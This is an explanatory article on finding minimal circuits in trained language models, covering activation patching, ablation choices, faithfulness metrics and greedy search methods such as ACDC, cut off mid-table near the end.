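# Greedy search for minimal circuits in trained neural networks, and how minimality and faithfulness are measured

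## Circuits, patching and the search for a small set of neurons

A circuit is a subset of a trained neural network's parts that researchers claim produces one behaviour, usually a narrow one such as choosing "is" or "are" to match a subject, or finishing a sentence with the right name. The search for circuits belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out from a network's internal numbers how it produces its answers. Researchers found the first circuits in language models largely by hand. Automatic searches now do much of this work, and many are greedy, meaning they add or remove one part at a time, check a score, and move on without revisiting the choice.

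### Inside a language model

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, each with an attention block followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The attention block contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between token positions. The MLP block contains neurons. Each neuron computes one number, called its activation, from the vector at a single position, and adds something to that vector in proportion to the activation. The output of a head or a whole block is also called an activation.

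Heads and neurons add to the vector at each position without overwriting it, so the vector is a running sum of everything the network's parts have produced there so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat this sum, the residual stream, as a channel that carries information between layers but computes nothing itself. A head's output from layer 2 is still available in layer 15 unless a part in between cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the model makes it as the next token.

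In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) looked for a grammar circuit in pythia-1b, a small model with 16 layers. Each layer has 8 attention heads and 8,192 MLP neurons, so the model has 128 heads and 131,072 neurons at every token position.

### The network as a graph

Since everything passes through one stream, the output of any part can reach the input of any later part. The network can therefore be drawn as a graph, with the parts as nodes and an edge wherever one part feeds another. GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks, with roughly 32,000 edges between them according to *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026).

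Researchers choose how finely to divide a network into components. "Component" here means whatever unit a given search keeps or drops, whether that is a neuron, an attention head, a whole block or a single connection (edge). In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) let the user decide whether a node is a neuron, an attention head or something else. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, divide more finely, counting the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes. A circuit is a subset of the components, and its complement is all the others. The sizes of two circuits are comparable only if both are counted in the same units, so a circuit with 26 heads cannot be called smaller or larger than one with 400 edges.

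To test a circuit, an experimenter runs the model and replaces the activations of some components with values from elsewhere before the computation continues. The components that the experimenter keeps compute their activations in the usual way, and the model's weights do not change.

### One patching run

Yao and colleagues work with sentences such as these:

- The key to the cabinet → is
- The keys to the cabinet → are

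The two prompts form a minimal pair, meaning that they differ only in the feature under study, here whether the subject is singular or plural, and that the model should answer them differently. They also line up token for token, so every activation in one run has a counterpart in the other. "Cabinet" is a distractor, because a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would choose "is" both times.

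Patching means replacing a component's activation on one input with its activation from a run on another input.

1. Run the model on "The keys to the cabinet" and store the activations.
2. Run it on "The key to the cabinet" and record how strongly it prefers "is" to "are".
3. Run it on "The key to the cabinet" again, but overwrite the chosen components with their stored values from step 1. Everything downstream that the experimenter has not overwritten recomputes from the altered stream.
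4. Record the preference again and compare.

The usual measure of preference is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, which is how Yao and colleagues write it. They chose 18 neurons and one attention head, and averaged the results over 192 sentence pairs of this form. In the table, "the key" and "the keys" represent all the pairs.

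| Run | Preference for "is" over "are" | As odds |
|---|---|---|
| "The key…", no intervention | +3.48 | about 32 to 1 for "is" |
| "The keys…", no intervention | −3.48 | about 32 to 1 for "are" |
| "The key…", with the 19 components patched from "The keys…" | −2.29 | about 10 to 1 for "are" |
| "The key…", with the same 19 components ablated | +0.76 | about 2 to 1 for "is" |

Patching nineteen components out of more than a hundred thousand was enough to reverse the model's answer. The input sentence still had a singular subject, but the model now ranked the plural verb above the singular one. The circuit's sufficiency was 83%, meaning that patching it moved the score 83% of the way to its value for the plural sentence.

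The last row of the table comes from a different operation, ablation, which replaces an activation with an uninformative value, such as zero or the component's average over a dataset (Yao and colleagues used the average). If the circuit carries the subject's number, ablating it should remove the information the model needs to choose, so its preference should fall towards zero. It fell by 78%, and this drop measures the circuit's necessity. Patching should reverse the preference, because the components then carry the wrong information instead of none.

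The two operations also differ in what they remove. Replacing a component's activation with its average removes everything that varies in it, relevant or not, while patching from a minimal pair changes only what differs between the two sentences. A component that signals that a verb should come next has nearly the same activation for "key" and "keys", so patching it has almost no effect, even though the model may well need it to produce any verb. Patching therefore finds a circuit for the contrast in the pair, and the choice of pair determines what the search can find.

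An experimenter can apply either operation to the circuit or to its complement. Replacing the complement leaves only the circuit working on the original input. Researchers then measure how close the model stays to its normal behaviour, and call this faithfulness. Yao and colleagues preferred to intervene on the circuit itself, partly because it is hard to say what the complement of a single component should include.

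### The search problem

In the example, the nineteen components were already known. The search problem is to take a model, a set of minimal pairs and a score, and find the smallest set of components, from any layers, that when patched makes the model behave as it would on the other sentence in the pair.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, formalize the search for a small set of neurons by patching, for networks made only of MLP layers. M(y) is the network's output on an input y, and X is a set of other inputs. The task is to find a set C of at most k neurons such that, for every x in X, the network still outputs M(y) when the neurons in C take their activations from the run on y and all the other neurons take theirs from the run on x. Lowering k until no such set exists gives the smallest one.

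Their definition requires exactly the same output. In practice, experimenters accept a circuit once its score comes within some tolerance, since even the nineteen components above fall short of a full reversal. They can't drop the limit on size, though, because without it the whole network would qualify, and that would explain nothing. Trying every set is impractical in a model of this size, because the number of sets doubles with each additional component.

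### Why the layers have to be searched together

The search can't generally be simplified by finding the few neurons that matter in each layer separately and combining the results, because a component's contribution depends on which other components are working normally.

The agreement circuit shows why. Ten of its neurons act at the subject, "key" or "keys", in layers 1 to 12. The attention head, in layer 13, moves information about number from the subject to the end of the phrase, where the model predicts the verb. The other eight neurons act there, in layers 14 and 15. Neurons cannot send information to another position, so the ten early ones can influence the verb only through attention heads, and most of that influence passes through this head. If a search ablates the head before it tests layer 5, the subject neurons in that layer will seem to have almost no effect, and the search will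 discard them. The same test could lead the search to keep them if the head were still in place.

The values of later components also include the contributions of earlier ones. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) illustrates this with an invented circuit for the phrase "Nobel Peace". A head in the first layer responds to "Nobel", and a neuron in the second layer combines the head's output with "Peace". One test runs the model on random words and restores one component at a time to its value from the proper phrase. Only restoring the neuron recovers the answer, because its value already includes the head's contribution, whereas restoring the head alone leaves "Peace" missing. The reverse test runs the model on the proper phrase and corrupts one component at a time, and it shows that the head, the neuron and both input words all matter. A search that restored only first-layer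 components, one at a time, would find nothing, even though the circuit includes a head in that layer.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that replacing the signals outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it, which then recompute under conditions unlike those in the intact model. Each deletion can therefore alter the value of everything downstream. The result of testing a neuron depends on which other components are active at the time, so the order in which a greedy search visits the components can affect the circuit it returns.

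### Why a small circuit is worth having

Researchers look for small circuits mainly because people have to read the result. Hadad and colleagues note that smaller circuits are commonly considered more interpretable, and Adolfi and colleagues want a short description that also lets its user predict or control what the network does. Eighteen neurons are few enough for a researcher to examine one by one. Yao and colleagues did this and concluded that the ten at the subject detect plural nouns.

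Arora and colleagues argue that faithful circuits could help people oversee a model by revealing reasoning steps it does not put into words, and that knowing a circuit gives people a way to steer the model. They also provide some of the best evidence that small circuits of neurons exist. On subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a model several times larger than pythia-1b, they got nearly perfect faithfulness from about 200 MLP neurons. Many researchers had assumed that individual neurons were the wrong unit of analysis, because a network may distribute one concept over a great many of them. Subject–verb agreement is only one simple piece of grammar, though, and other behaviours may not have such small circuits.

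### The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

Much of the vocabulary for judging circuits comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct completion is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Across 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

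Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand. They first looked for heads that directly affected the logits, then for heads that affected those heads, and so on back towards the input. To do this, they developed path patching, which replaces a head's activation only along the routes from it to a chosen target. They ended with 26 attention heads in seven classes. At the core of the circuit, some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others use that signal to steer attention away from "John", and the name movers copy the remaining name to the output. The researchers let the MLP blocks run normally throughout, so the circuit describes only the role of attention heads.

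"Interpretability in the Wild" proposed three criteria for judging a claimed circuit. A circuit is faithful if it performs the task about as well as the whole model, and the paper's circuit kept 87% of the model's average logit difference. It is complete if it contains every component the model uses for the task, and minimal if it contains no components irrelevant to the task.

The smallest sufficient set of components may not be complete. The 26 heads include backup name movers, which take over the copying only if the regular ones are ablated. A search that rewards only a good score from few components is likely to drop these backups, but a complete circuit has to include them because the model can use them.

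The circuit is still a standard test case, but it has done less well in newer checks. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, scored it on a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 matches a model with every component in the graph ablated. It scored 0.956 when they replaced the activations of components outside the circuit with average activations, but only 0.644 when they used activations from other sentences. They also separately tested the rare prompts on which GPT-2 small picks the wrong name. With average activations, the circuit made the same mistake on only 15.2% of these prompts and picked the correct name on the rest, since there were only two names to choose from. This mismatch has little effect on an average over all prompts, because the model is so rarely wrong.

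## Choosing the intervention and measuring faithfulness

The indirect object circuit's two scores, 0.956 and 0.644, came from the same heads in the same model, and only the replacement activations differed. A greedy search relies only on scores like these to decide whether to keep or drop a component. Before running one, researchers therefore have to choose what to measure at the output, what to substitute for the missing components, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. Each choice can change which circuit scores best.

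### What to score at the output

Logit difference suits tasks with two competing answers. It changes gradually, so it registers components that contribute only a little. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), a study of patching on the IOI task, prefers it to accuracy as a measure of a patch's success. But logit difference ignores every token except the two it compares. Suppose that after "The key to the cabinet", the full model gives "is" a logit of 10 and "are" 6.5, with everything else lower, while the circuit gives "is" 5, "are" 1.5 and "the" 9. The logit difference is 3.5 in both cases, so the circuit looks perfect by this measure, even though its most likely next token is "the" rather than "is".

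Accuracy, the share of prompts for which the model ranks the right answer first, is easier to understand but much coarser. Ablating the agreement circuit cut the average preference for the right verb from 3.48 to 0.76. A sentence with exactly those values would count as correct both before and after ablation, so its accuracy would not change. Accuracy also depends on which answers are compared. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B completed 71% of IOI prompts correctly when all tokens were considered, and 100% when only the two names were.

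Some studies use the probability of the right answer instead. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) warned that this can miss negative components, which make the right answer less likely. If the probability is already close to zero, a negative component can barely lower it further, but it can still lower the logit.

KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) compares the whole output distribution with the full model's:

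KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) · log(P(t) / Q(t))

The sum runs over all tokens t, with P(t) the full model's probability for a token and Q(t) the circuit's. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. It would detect the stray "the" above. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, point out that KL divergence works for any task, since it doesn't require a right and a wrong answer. Because the full model is the reference, a circuit also has to reproduce the model's mistakes to score well. The drawback is that KL divergence also counts irrelevant differences. If the circuit shifts probability from "is" to "was", both of them singular, the divergence rises, and a search may keep components that have nothing to do with grammatical number.

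### What to put in place of the missing components

Zero is the simplest replacement, but it isn't neutral. A component may have nearly the same non-zero activation on every input, and later layers may depend on it. Zeros can also fall outside the model's normal range, and Hanna and colleagues cite a warning that this may break the model even when the ablated component is unimportant. A search that uses zeros may therefore keep parts that the model needs to produce sensible text of any kind.

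Averages avoid some of this because they preserve whatever is constant across the dataset, but they can still be unrealistic. If a neuron's activation is 0 for singular subjects and 4 for plural ones, averaging sets it to 2, a value it never has in normal use. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) acknowledges this sort of objection and notes that averaging can also remove variation the model depends on. The study used averages anyway because even one condition of causal scrubbing, a stricter test, was much harder to satisfy. Causal scrubbing replaces activations with values from other inputs that should make no difference if the proposed explanation is right.

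Mueller and colleagues replace a component's activation with one from another input because that is a value the component really takes. However, the replacement carries information about the wrong input. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish damage from deletion, which is the loss of information about the current input, from damage from spoofing, which is the insertion of false information. Spoofing can make the model treat the input as a different one or give later layers contradictory signals. To measure a component's importance, Li and Janson want to capture the damage from deletion with as little spoofing as possible.

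Their solution is to replace the component with whichever constant does least harm:

a* = the value a that minimizes the average loss between M with the component set to a, and M

They find a* by gradient descent. Since the constant is the same for every prompt, it contains no information about any particular prompt. No other replacement that ignores the prompt can give a lower average loss. If the replacement is random, its average loss is an average of the losses for different constants, which can't be lower than the loss for the best constant.

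Li and Janson compared the options on IOI by ablating the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small one at a time. The table's last column gives the loss under the best constant as a percentage of the loss under each replacement, for the median component.

| Replacement | What happens to the information | Best constant's loss, relative to this one |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Removes everything, including the component's usual level | 11.1% |
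| Average over the task's prompts | Removes what varies between prompts | 33.0% |
| Value from a random prompt of the task | Removes this prompt's information and adds another's | 17.7% |
| Value from a matched prompt with other names | Changes only what differs between the two prompts | 88.9% |

About nine-tenths of the damage measured under zero ablation was avoidable for a typical component. Using the matched prompt gives results close to those from the best constant, which supports using minimal pairs where they exist.

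The differences are large for whole circuits too. With 1,000 edges kept, the best IOI circuit under optimal constants had a KL divergence 32% lower than the best one under matched prompts, 62% lower than under averages and 88% lower than under random prompts. The hand-built IOI circuit also compared better under optimal constants, where the best circuit of the same size had a KL divergence only 29% lower. Under the other three replacements, optimized circuits with fewer edges had a KL divergence 84–85% lower than the hand-built circuit's.

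Optimal constants still have drawbacks for a greedy search. The best constants depend on which other components are missing, so the search would have to refit them for every candidate it tests, which Li and Janson call intractable. A constant fit on the task's own prompts may also give the circuit general help, for example by making names more likely. Mueller and colleagues found that circuits from searches with matched prompts outperformed those from searches with averages or optimal constants, but they scored all the circuits with matched prompts, so this result is unsurprising.

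The choice of matched prompts can change the task being studied. If the second IOI prompt contains a random name in place of one of the originals, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random one, as Mueller and colleagues note. *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends narrow changes while exploring and a wide range of changes for confirming a finished circuit. In ESM-3, a language model for proteins, *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) tried several ways of making the second input and found that the choice affected the circuit's size more than the underlying mechanism. A count of components is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the second input was made.

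### The normalized score

Raw scores are hard to compare between tasks, so researchers usually place them on a scale from the fully ablated model to the intact one:

faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the average output score, M is the full model, C is the circuit with all other components ablated, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. If the logit difference is 3.5 for the full model, 0.3 for the fully ablated model and 2.9 for the circuit, the circuit's faithfulness is (2.9 − 0.3) / (3.5 − 0.3) = 2.6 / 3.2, or 0.81. Dividing 2.9 by 3.5 would give 0.83, which is higher because it counts the 0.3 that remains after full ablation as part of the circuit's contribution.

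The bottom of the scale, m(∅), depends on the replacement value. If the activations come from the other half of a minimal pair, replacing all of them makes the model behave as it does on the other sentence, so m(∅) might be −3.5. The same circuit, with m still at 2.9, would now score 0.91. A circuit that left the model with no preference between the two answers would score 0.5, which could be mistaken for partial success.

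Averaging faithfulness over prompts can hide errors that cancel. Suppose that on two prompts the full model scores 3.5 and the ablated model 0.3, while the circuit scores 5.1 on one prompt and 1.9 on the other. Its faithfulness is 1.5 on the first and 0.5 on the second, so the average is 1, although the circuit matches the model on neither. Averaging the absolute distance from 1 instead gives 0.5. KL divergences don't cancel either, because they can't be negative.

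Scores above 1 also occur in real circuits. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for a circuit in Pythia-70m, a very small language model, on one type of temporarily ambiguous sentence. The circuit preferred one reading about three and a half times as strongly as the full model did. This can happen when the complement contains negative components, since ablating them strengthens the preference for the answer. A circuit for a related task in a larger model, Gemma, scored only 0.07. Adding more components moved faithfulness towards 1, but slowly and unsteadily.

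A score of 3.48 is fine for finding components that help the model answer, but badly wrong as a description of the model's behaviour. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits that recover at least 85% of the model's performance. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), a study of refusal and sycophancy, uses the same threshold and reports values above 100% without clipping them. The Pythia circuit would pass a rule with only a lower limit. A greedy search for a circuit that matches the model also needs an upper limit, and adding a helpful component can then make a passing circuit fail by pushing its score above that limit.

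### Patching the circuit into another run

Faithfulness shows what the circuit can do while the rest of the network is ablated. The alternative is to leave the rest working and intervene on the circuit. Yao and colleagues define their two scores this way. They write G for the logit difference in favour of the verb that fits the original sentence:

sufficiency(C) = (G(original) − G(C patched)) / (G(original) − G(other))

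necessity(C) = (G(original) − G(C averaged)) / G(original)

"C patched" is the run on the original sentence with the circuit's activations taken from the other sentence, and "C averaged" is the run on the original sentence with the circuit mean-ablated. "Other" is the normal run on the other sentence. The agreement circuit's nineteen components have a sufficiency of (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48), or 83%, and a necessity of (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48, or 78%.

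Tests of faithfulness and sufficiency hold different parts of the network fixed. To test faithfulness, the experimenter ablates the complement, which fixes its activations, so the circuit has to compute the answer itself. To test sufficiency, the experimenter patches the circuit with activations copied from a complete run on the other sentence and lets everything outside it recompute. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that the patched signal can then travel along connections outside the circuit. Patching is an easier test for components late in the network, because their copied activations already contain the results of earlier layers. A set of late components could therefore have high sufficiency and still fail to produce the answer alone.

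Researchers use the terms "necessity" and "sufficiency" differently. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) uses a score called kill, which measures how much of the original preference disappears when the circuit's activations are replaced with those from the other prompt. The paper describes kill as a measure of necessity, but Yao and colleagues use the same formula for sufficiency, apart from what counts as replacing everything. Both descriptions are reasonable, because if plural activations turn "is" into "are", they were enough to produce "are", and the singular ones they replaced were needed for "is". Readers therefore need to know what replaced the circuit's activations to interpret a percentage labelled "necessity".

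Whether a test restores or corrupts components also affects what it finds. In the invented "Nobel Peace" circuit, whose parts work only together, corrupting one component at a time revealed more than restoring one at a time. *How to use and interpret activation patching* explains that the results are reversed when either of two components, A or B, is enough to produce the output. Restoring A then repairs the output, but corrupting A does nothing because B is still there. A search that tests components one at a time will therefore miss parts that work only together if it restores them, and parts that have a substitute if it corrupts them.

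Faithfulness has a blind spot of its own. It shows how much of the behaviour a circuit can support, but, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues note, the intact model may not depend on that circuit, because components elsewhere can compensate when it is gone. (The completeness criterion covers such backups.)

High necessity also doesn't show that a circuit is specific to one task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits of heads and MLP blocks for six tasks in five models. With one standard method of ranking components, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating other tasks' circuits. The circuits were necessary largely because they contained components that many tasks share.

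### How far the method can move the score

In 2024, Miller and colleagues examined how much published faithfulness scores owed to the details of the test. They listed six choices:

- how finely to divide the network
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- which replacement value to use
- whether to ablate at every token position or only at some
- whether to destroy the right signal or restore it
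- whether to intervene on the circuit or its complement

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

They then rescored the IOI circuit, which had originally kept 87% of the model's logit difference when nodes were ablated with average activations at specified token positions. Ablating edges instead raised the score substantially. The median was well over 100% with edges and specified positions, the closest match to what the circuit's discoverers had proposed. Ablating with activations from other prompts gave lower scores than ablating with averages, and ablating at every position also lowered the scores. Across the combinations, scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%.

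The faithfulness score also depended on the order of the arithmetic. The original calculation averaged the logit differences first and then took the percentage. Miller and colleagues got much higher figures by taking a percentage for each prompt and then averaging. For example, suppose the full model scores 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit scores 3 and 1. The ratio of the averages is 2 / 2.25, or 89%, while the separate ratios are 75% and 200%, which average 138%. When the full model's difference is close to zero, a single prompt can dominate the average of the ratios, and Miller and colleagues found a few prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of per cent.

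The result was even starker for a second circuit, which was meant only to locate where Pythia 2.8B, a mid-sized language model, recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. With everything mean-ablated, the model was right about a third of the time, as random guessing would be. When the replacement activations came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, the circuit scored 0%, because those activations supplied a wrong answer. This score doesn't refute the claim about where the recall happens, but it shows that the choice of replacement activations can change the task on which a circuit is tested.

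Miller and colleagues made the same point with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. The edge looks dispensable when its activations are replaced with those from another input, because the positions are unchanged, but it looks essential when they are replaced with zeros, which erase the positions. The model therefore has two correct circuits, one for each replacement. Three automatic methods that searched with activations from other inputs had appeared to miss part of the circuit when they were judged against the zero-ablation circuit, but all three scored perfectly against the circuit that matched their replacement.

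Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) later found similar sensitivity in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which studied a copying task in five Pythia models. A common way to test a circuit of edges is to keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit. This raised apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. Miller and colleagues saw the opposite for IOI, where edge-level tests gave the higher scores, so no standard correction would make results from the two methods comparable.

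Some findings hold when the method changes. Li and Subramani used zeros in their main experiments, then repeated them with averages and reached the same conclusions. Broad comparisons between kinds of circuit are probably less sensitive to the method than an exact faithfulness percentage for one circuit. But in a search that stops at, say, 85% faithfulness, that percentage determines how many components remain.

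### Scores over a range of sizes

Faithfulness also depends on how many components the circuit may keep, so comparing searches at a single size can be misleading. Suppose one search finds circuits with a faithfulness of 0.4 at 0.5% of the edges and 0.95 at 2%, while another reaches 0.7 and 0.85 at the same sizes. The second looks better at the smaller size and the first at the larger. If faithfulness overshoots, rising from 0 to 2 as edges are added, it passes through 1, and someone who tested only that size would mistake the circuit for a perfect match.

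The benchmark of Mueller and colleagues, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), therefore summarizes faithfulness over ten sizes, from 0.1% of a model's edges to all of them. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit with a proportion k of the edges, the two scores are:

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and the line at 1, so 0 is best. Both areas are integrals from 0 to 1, which the benchmark approximates from the ten measurements. To compare circuits made of different units, MIB counts a node as all its outgoing edges and a neuron as a fraction of them. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the report on a competition for circuit-finding methods, uses the same scores and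 counting method.

If the curve never rises above 1, CMD is 1 minus CPR and adds no information. Random circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small, for example, had a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75. This relation no longer holds when the curve rises above 1. Mueller and colleagues also build the circuits differently for each score. For CPR they rank edges by how much each one helps the right answer, and for CMD by the size of the effect in either direction, which keeps edges that work against the answer. From the same patching measurements on GPT-2 small, the first ranking produced circuits that outperform the model, with a CPR of 2.30, and the second produced circuits that closely match it, with a CMD of 0.02.

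The smallest circuits are the ones a person could hope to understand, but they have little effect on either score. Because the size scale is linear, circuits with more than 20% of the edges account for 80% of the range, while those with less than 2% of the edges account for only 2% of it.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead propose averaging faithfulness over a logarithmic scale of circuit sizes, with each value capped at 1 so that overshoot is neither rewarded nor penalized. They call this the circuit recognition score (CRS). They compared two faithfulness curves for subject–verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. One shows some recovery even at the smallest sizes, while the other shows none below roughly 1% of the components and later exceeds the full model's score.

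| Summary (higher is better) | Early curve | Late curve |
|---|---|---|
| CPR | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| 1 − CMD | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| CRS | 0.76 | 0.59 |

Both MIB scores rank the late curve higher, but CRS ranks the early curve higher, which is clearly more useful when searching for a minimal circuit. Because CRS is capped, however, it can't distinguish a circuit that matches the model from one that overshoots by a factor of three, so it needs to be used with CMD.

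The score a method optimizes also affects which measures it scores well on. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared their method, which learns by patching the circuit, with one that learns by patching the complement. Across fifteen combinations of model and task, the second method had higher faithfulness in eight, while theirs had a higher kill score in twelve.

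## Greedy search by testing one component at a time

Once researchers have chosen the intervention and the score, they can search greedily by forward selection, which starts from an empty circuit and adds components, or by backward elimination, which starts from the full network and removes them. Neither method undoes earlier steps, which makes both practical for large networks but means they can miss the smallest circuit.

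### The two procedures

Forward selection works as follows.

1. Start with an empty circuit.
2. For each component outside the circuit, score the circuit with that component added.
3. Add the component that gives the best score.
4. Run the faithfulness test, which checks whether the circuit's score is within a chosen tolerance of the full model's. If the circuit passes, stop. Otherwise return to step 2.

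Backward elimination goes the other way.

1. Start with the full network and put its components in some order.
2. Delete the next component and run the faithfulness test on what remains.
3. If the circuit passes, leave the component out. If it fails, put the component back.
4. At the end of the order, go through the surviving components again. Stop after a pass that deletes nothing.

Many searches make only one pass. This is enough if the test is monotonic, meaning that adding components never makes a passing circuit fail. Otherwise, a component that the search had to keep at first may become unnecessary after later deletions. A slower variant tries deleting each remaining component at every step and removes the one whose loss does the least harm, so it needs an order only to break ties.

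Forward selection can also stop at a fixed size or when no addition improves the score. The second rule is risky because two components that work only together will each look useless when added separately.

The tolerance can apply to the whole circuit or to each step. A tolerance on each step doesn't limit the total decline in the score, because a hundred deletions that each worsen it by just under 0.01 could together worsen it by almost 1.

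### Attention heads and gender bias in GPT-2

An early use of forward selection in a language model comes from Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, a study of gender bias in GPT-2. For attention heads, they used prompts such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" makes "she" the nurse, which fits the stereotype, while "was screaming" makes "she" the farmer. They measured the probability of the second continuation divided by that of the first. Then they changed "she" to "he", stored the attention patterns from that run, and patched some of them into the run on the original prompt:

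effect = (ratio with the heads patched / original ratio) − 1

The study used two methods to choose heads. GREEDY is forward selection, which at each step adds the head that most increases the effect of the heads already chosen. TOP-K measures each head's effect alone and takes the k highest. In GPT-2 small, ten heads were enough to match the effect of patching all 144. The first six heads that GREEDY chose were in layers 4 and 5. Across four sizes of GPT-2, the share of heads needed was 6–8% on this dataset and 4–5% on a similar one.

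The neuron experiments used simpler prompts, such as "The nurse said that", and compared "he" with "she". "Neuron" here means one number in the vector that a layer passes on, rather than a unit inside an MLP block. Vig and colleagues used only TOP-K for neurons, in batches of 96, because GREEDY rescores every remaining neuron after each addition and would have required too much computation. Patching about 4% of the neurons matched the effect of patching all of them. More than half of the selected neurons were in the word embeddings or the first layer.

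TOP-K ignores interactions between components. This mattered little for heads, whose separate effects added up to within 12% of their joint effect. But for neurons in GPT-2 small, the separate effects summed to only 4.0, while the joint effect was 112.3. Vig and colleagues concluded that the neurons amplify one another. Some of the gap probably arises because the effect is measured as a change in a ratio, and independent changes to a ratio multiply. Many small increases that sum to 4.0 would compound to roughly a 55-fold increase. Either way, testing neurons alone doesn't reliably show which ones work best together, so fewer than 4% of neurons might have been enough.

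If adding a component never lowers the score, and each component helps less as the set grows, forward selection is guaranteed to find a set that scores at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score for its size. Vig and colleagues note that their measure meets neither condition, and many heads and neurons reduced the effect when added.

### ACDC: deleting connections from the output backwards

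*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automates a form of backward elimination in which the components are connections. Its algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), takes a set of prompts, a corrupted version of each prompt, and a threshold τ. G is the full network and H is the circuit so far.

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store the activations. Set H equal to G.
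2. Visit the nodes from the output back to the input, so that each node comes up only after all the nodes it feeds.
3. For each connection into the current node, replace the signal it carries with the stored one. Call the resulting circuit H′.
4. Compute KL(G‖H′) − KL(G‖H), the amount by which this deletion moves the output further from the full model's.
5. If the increase is less than τ, make the deletion permanent. Otherwise restore the connection.
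6. After the last node, return H.

The backward order is useful because the search decides which of a node's outgoing connections to keep before it reaches the node. If it keeps none, nothing entering the node can affect the output, so the search deletes all the incoming connections too.

The user still has to choose the order in which to test the connections into each node. By default, Conmy and colleagues tested those from later layers first and, within a layer, those from higher-numbered heads first. Head numbers have no meaning, but reversing the order of the heads gave better results on one task. That task was induction, in which a model continues a sequence that it has already seen in the text, such as completing "Durs" as "Dursley".

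The choice of τ largely determines the circuit's size. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on a four-layer model that fills in variable names in Python function documentation, and compared the results with a circuit other researchers had found by hand. A positive logit difference in the table means that, on average, the model gives the right name a higher logit than the highest-scoring wrong one.

| Circuit | Connections | KL divergence from full model | Average logit difference |
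|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| ACDC, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC, τ = 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| Hand-built circuit | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |

With the higher threshold, ACDC found nearly the same circuit as the human researchers. But neither of these small circuits can do the task alone, since on average both score a wrong name higher than the correct one. The final divergence of 1.2 is more than twelve times τ, because τ limits only the loss at each step.

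The best-known result is for the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. All 68 belonged to the circuit earlier researchers had found by hand, and they included all five of its component types. On IOI, with τ = 0.0575 and 50 prompts from a single template, ACDC took eight minutes on one GPU to return a circuit with nine attention heads, all of which were among the 26 in the hand-built circuit. Some runs that kept more than a tenth of the connections took several hours.

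Each of these results comes from a single threshold. Conmy and colleagues also ran ACDC over a range of thresholds and measured how well it separated the connections in the hand-built circuits from the rest. They used the area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance.

| Score and replacement | Docstrings | Greater-Than | IOI |
|---|---|---|---|
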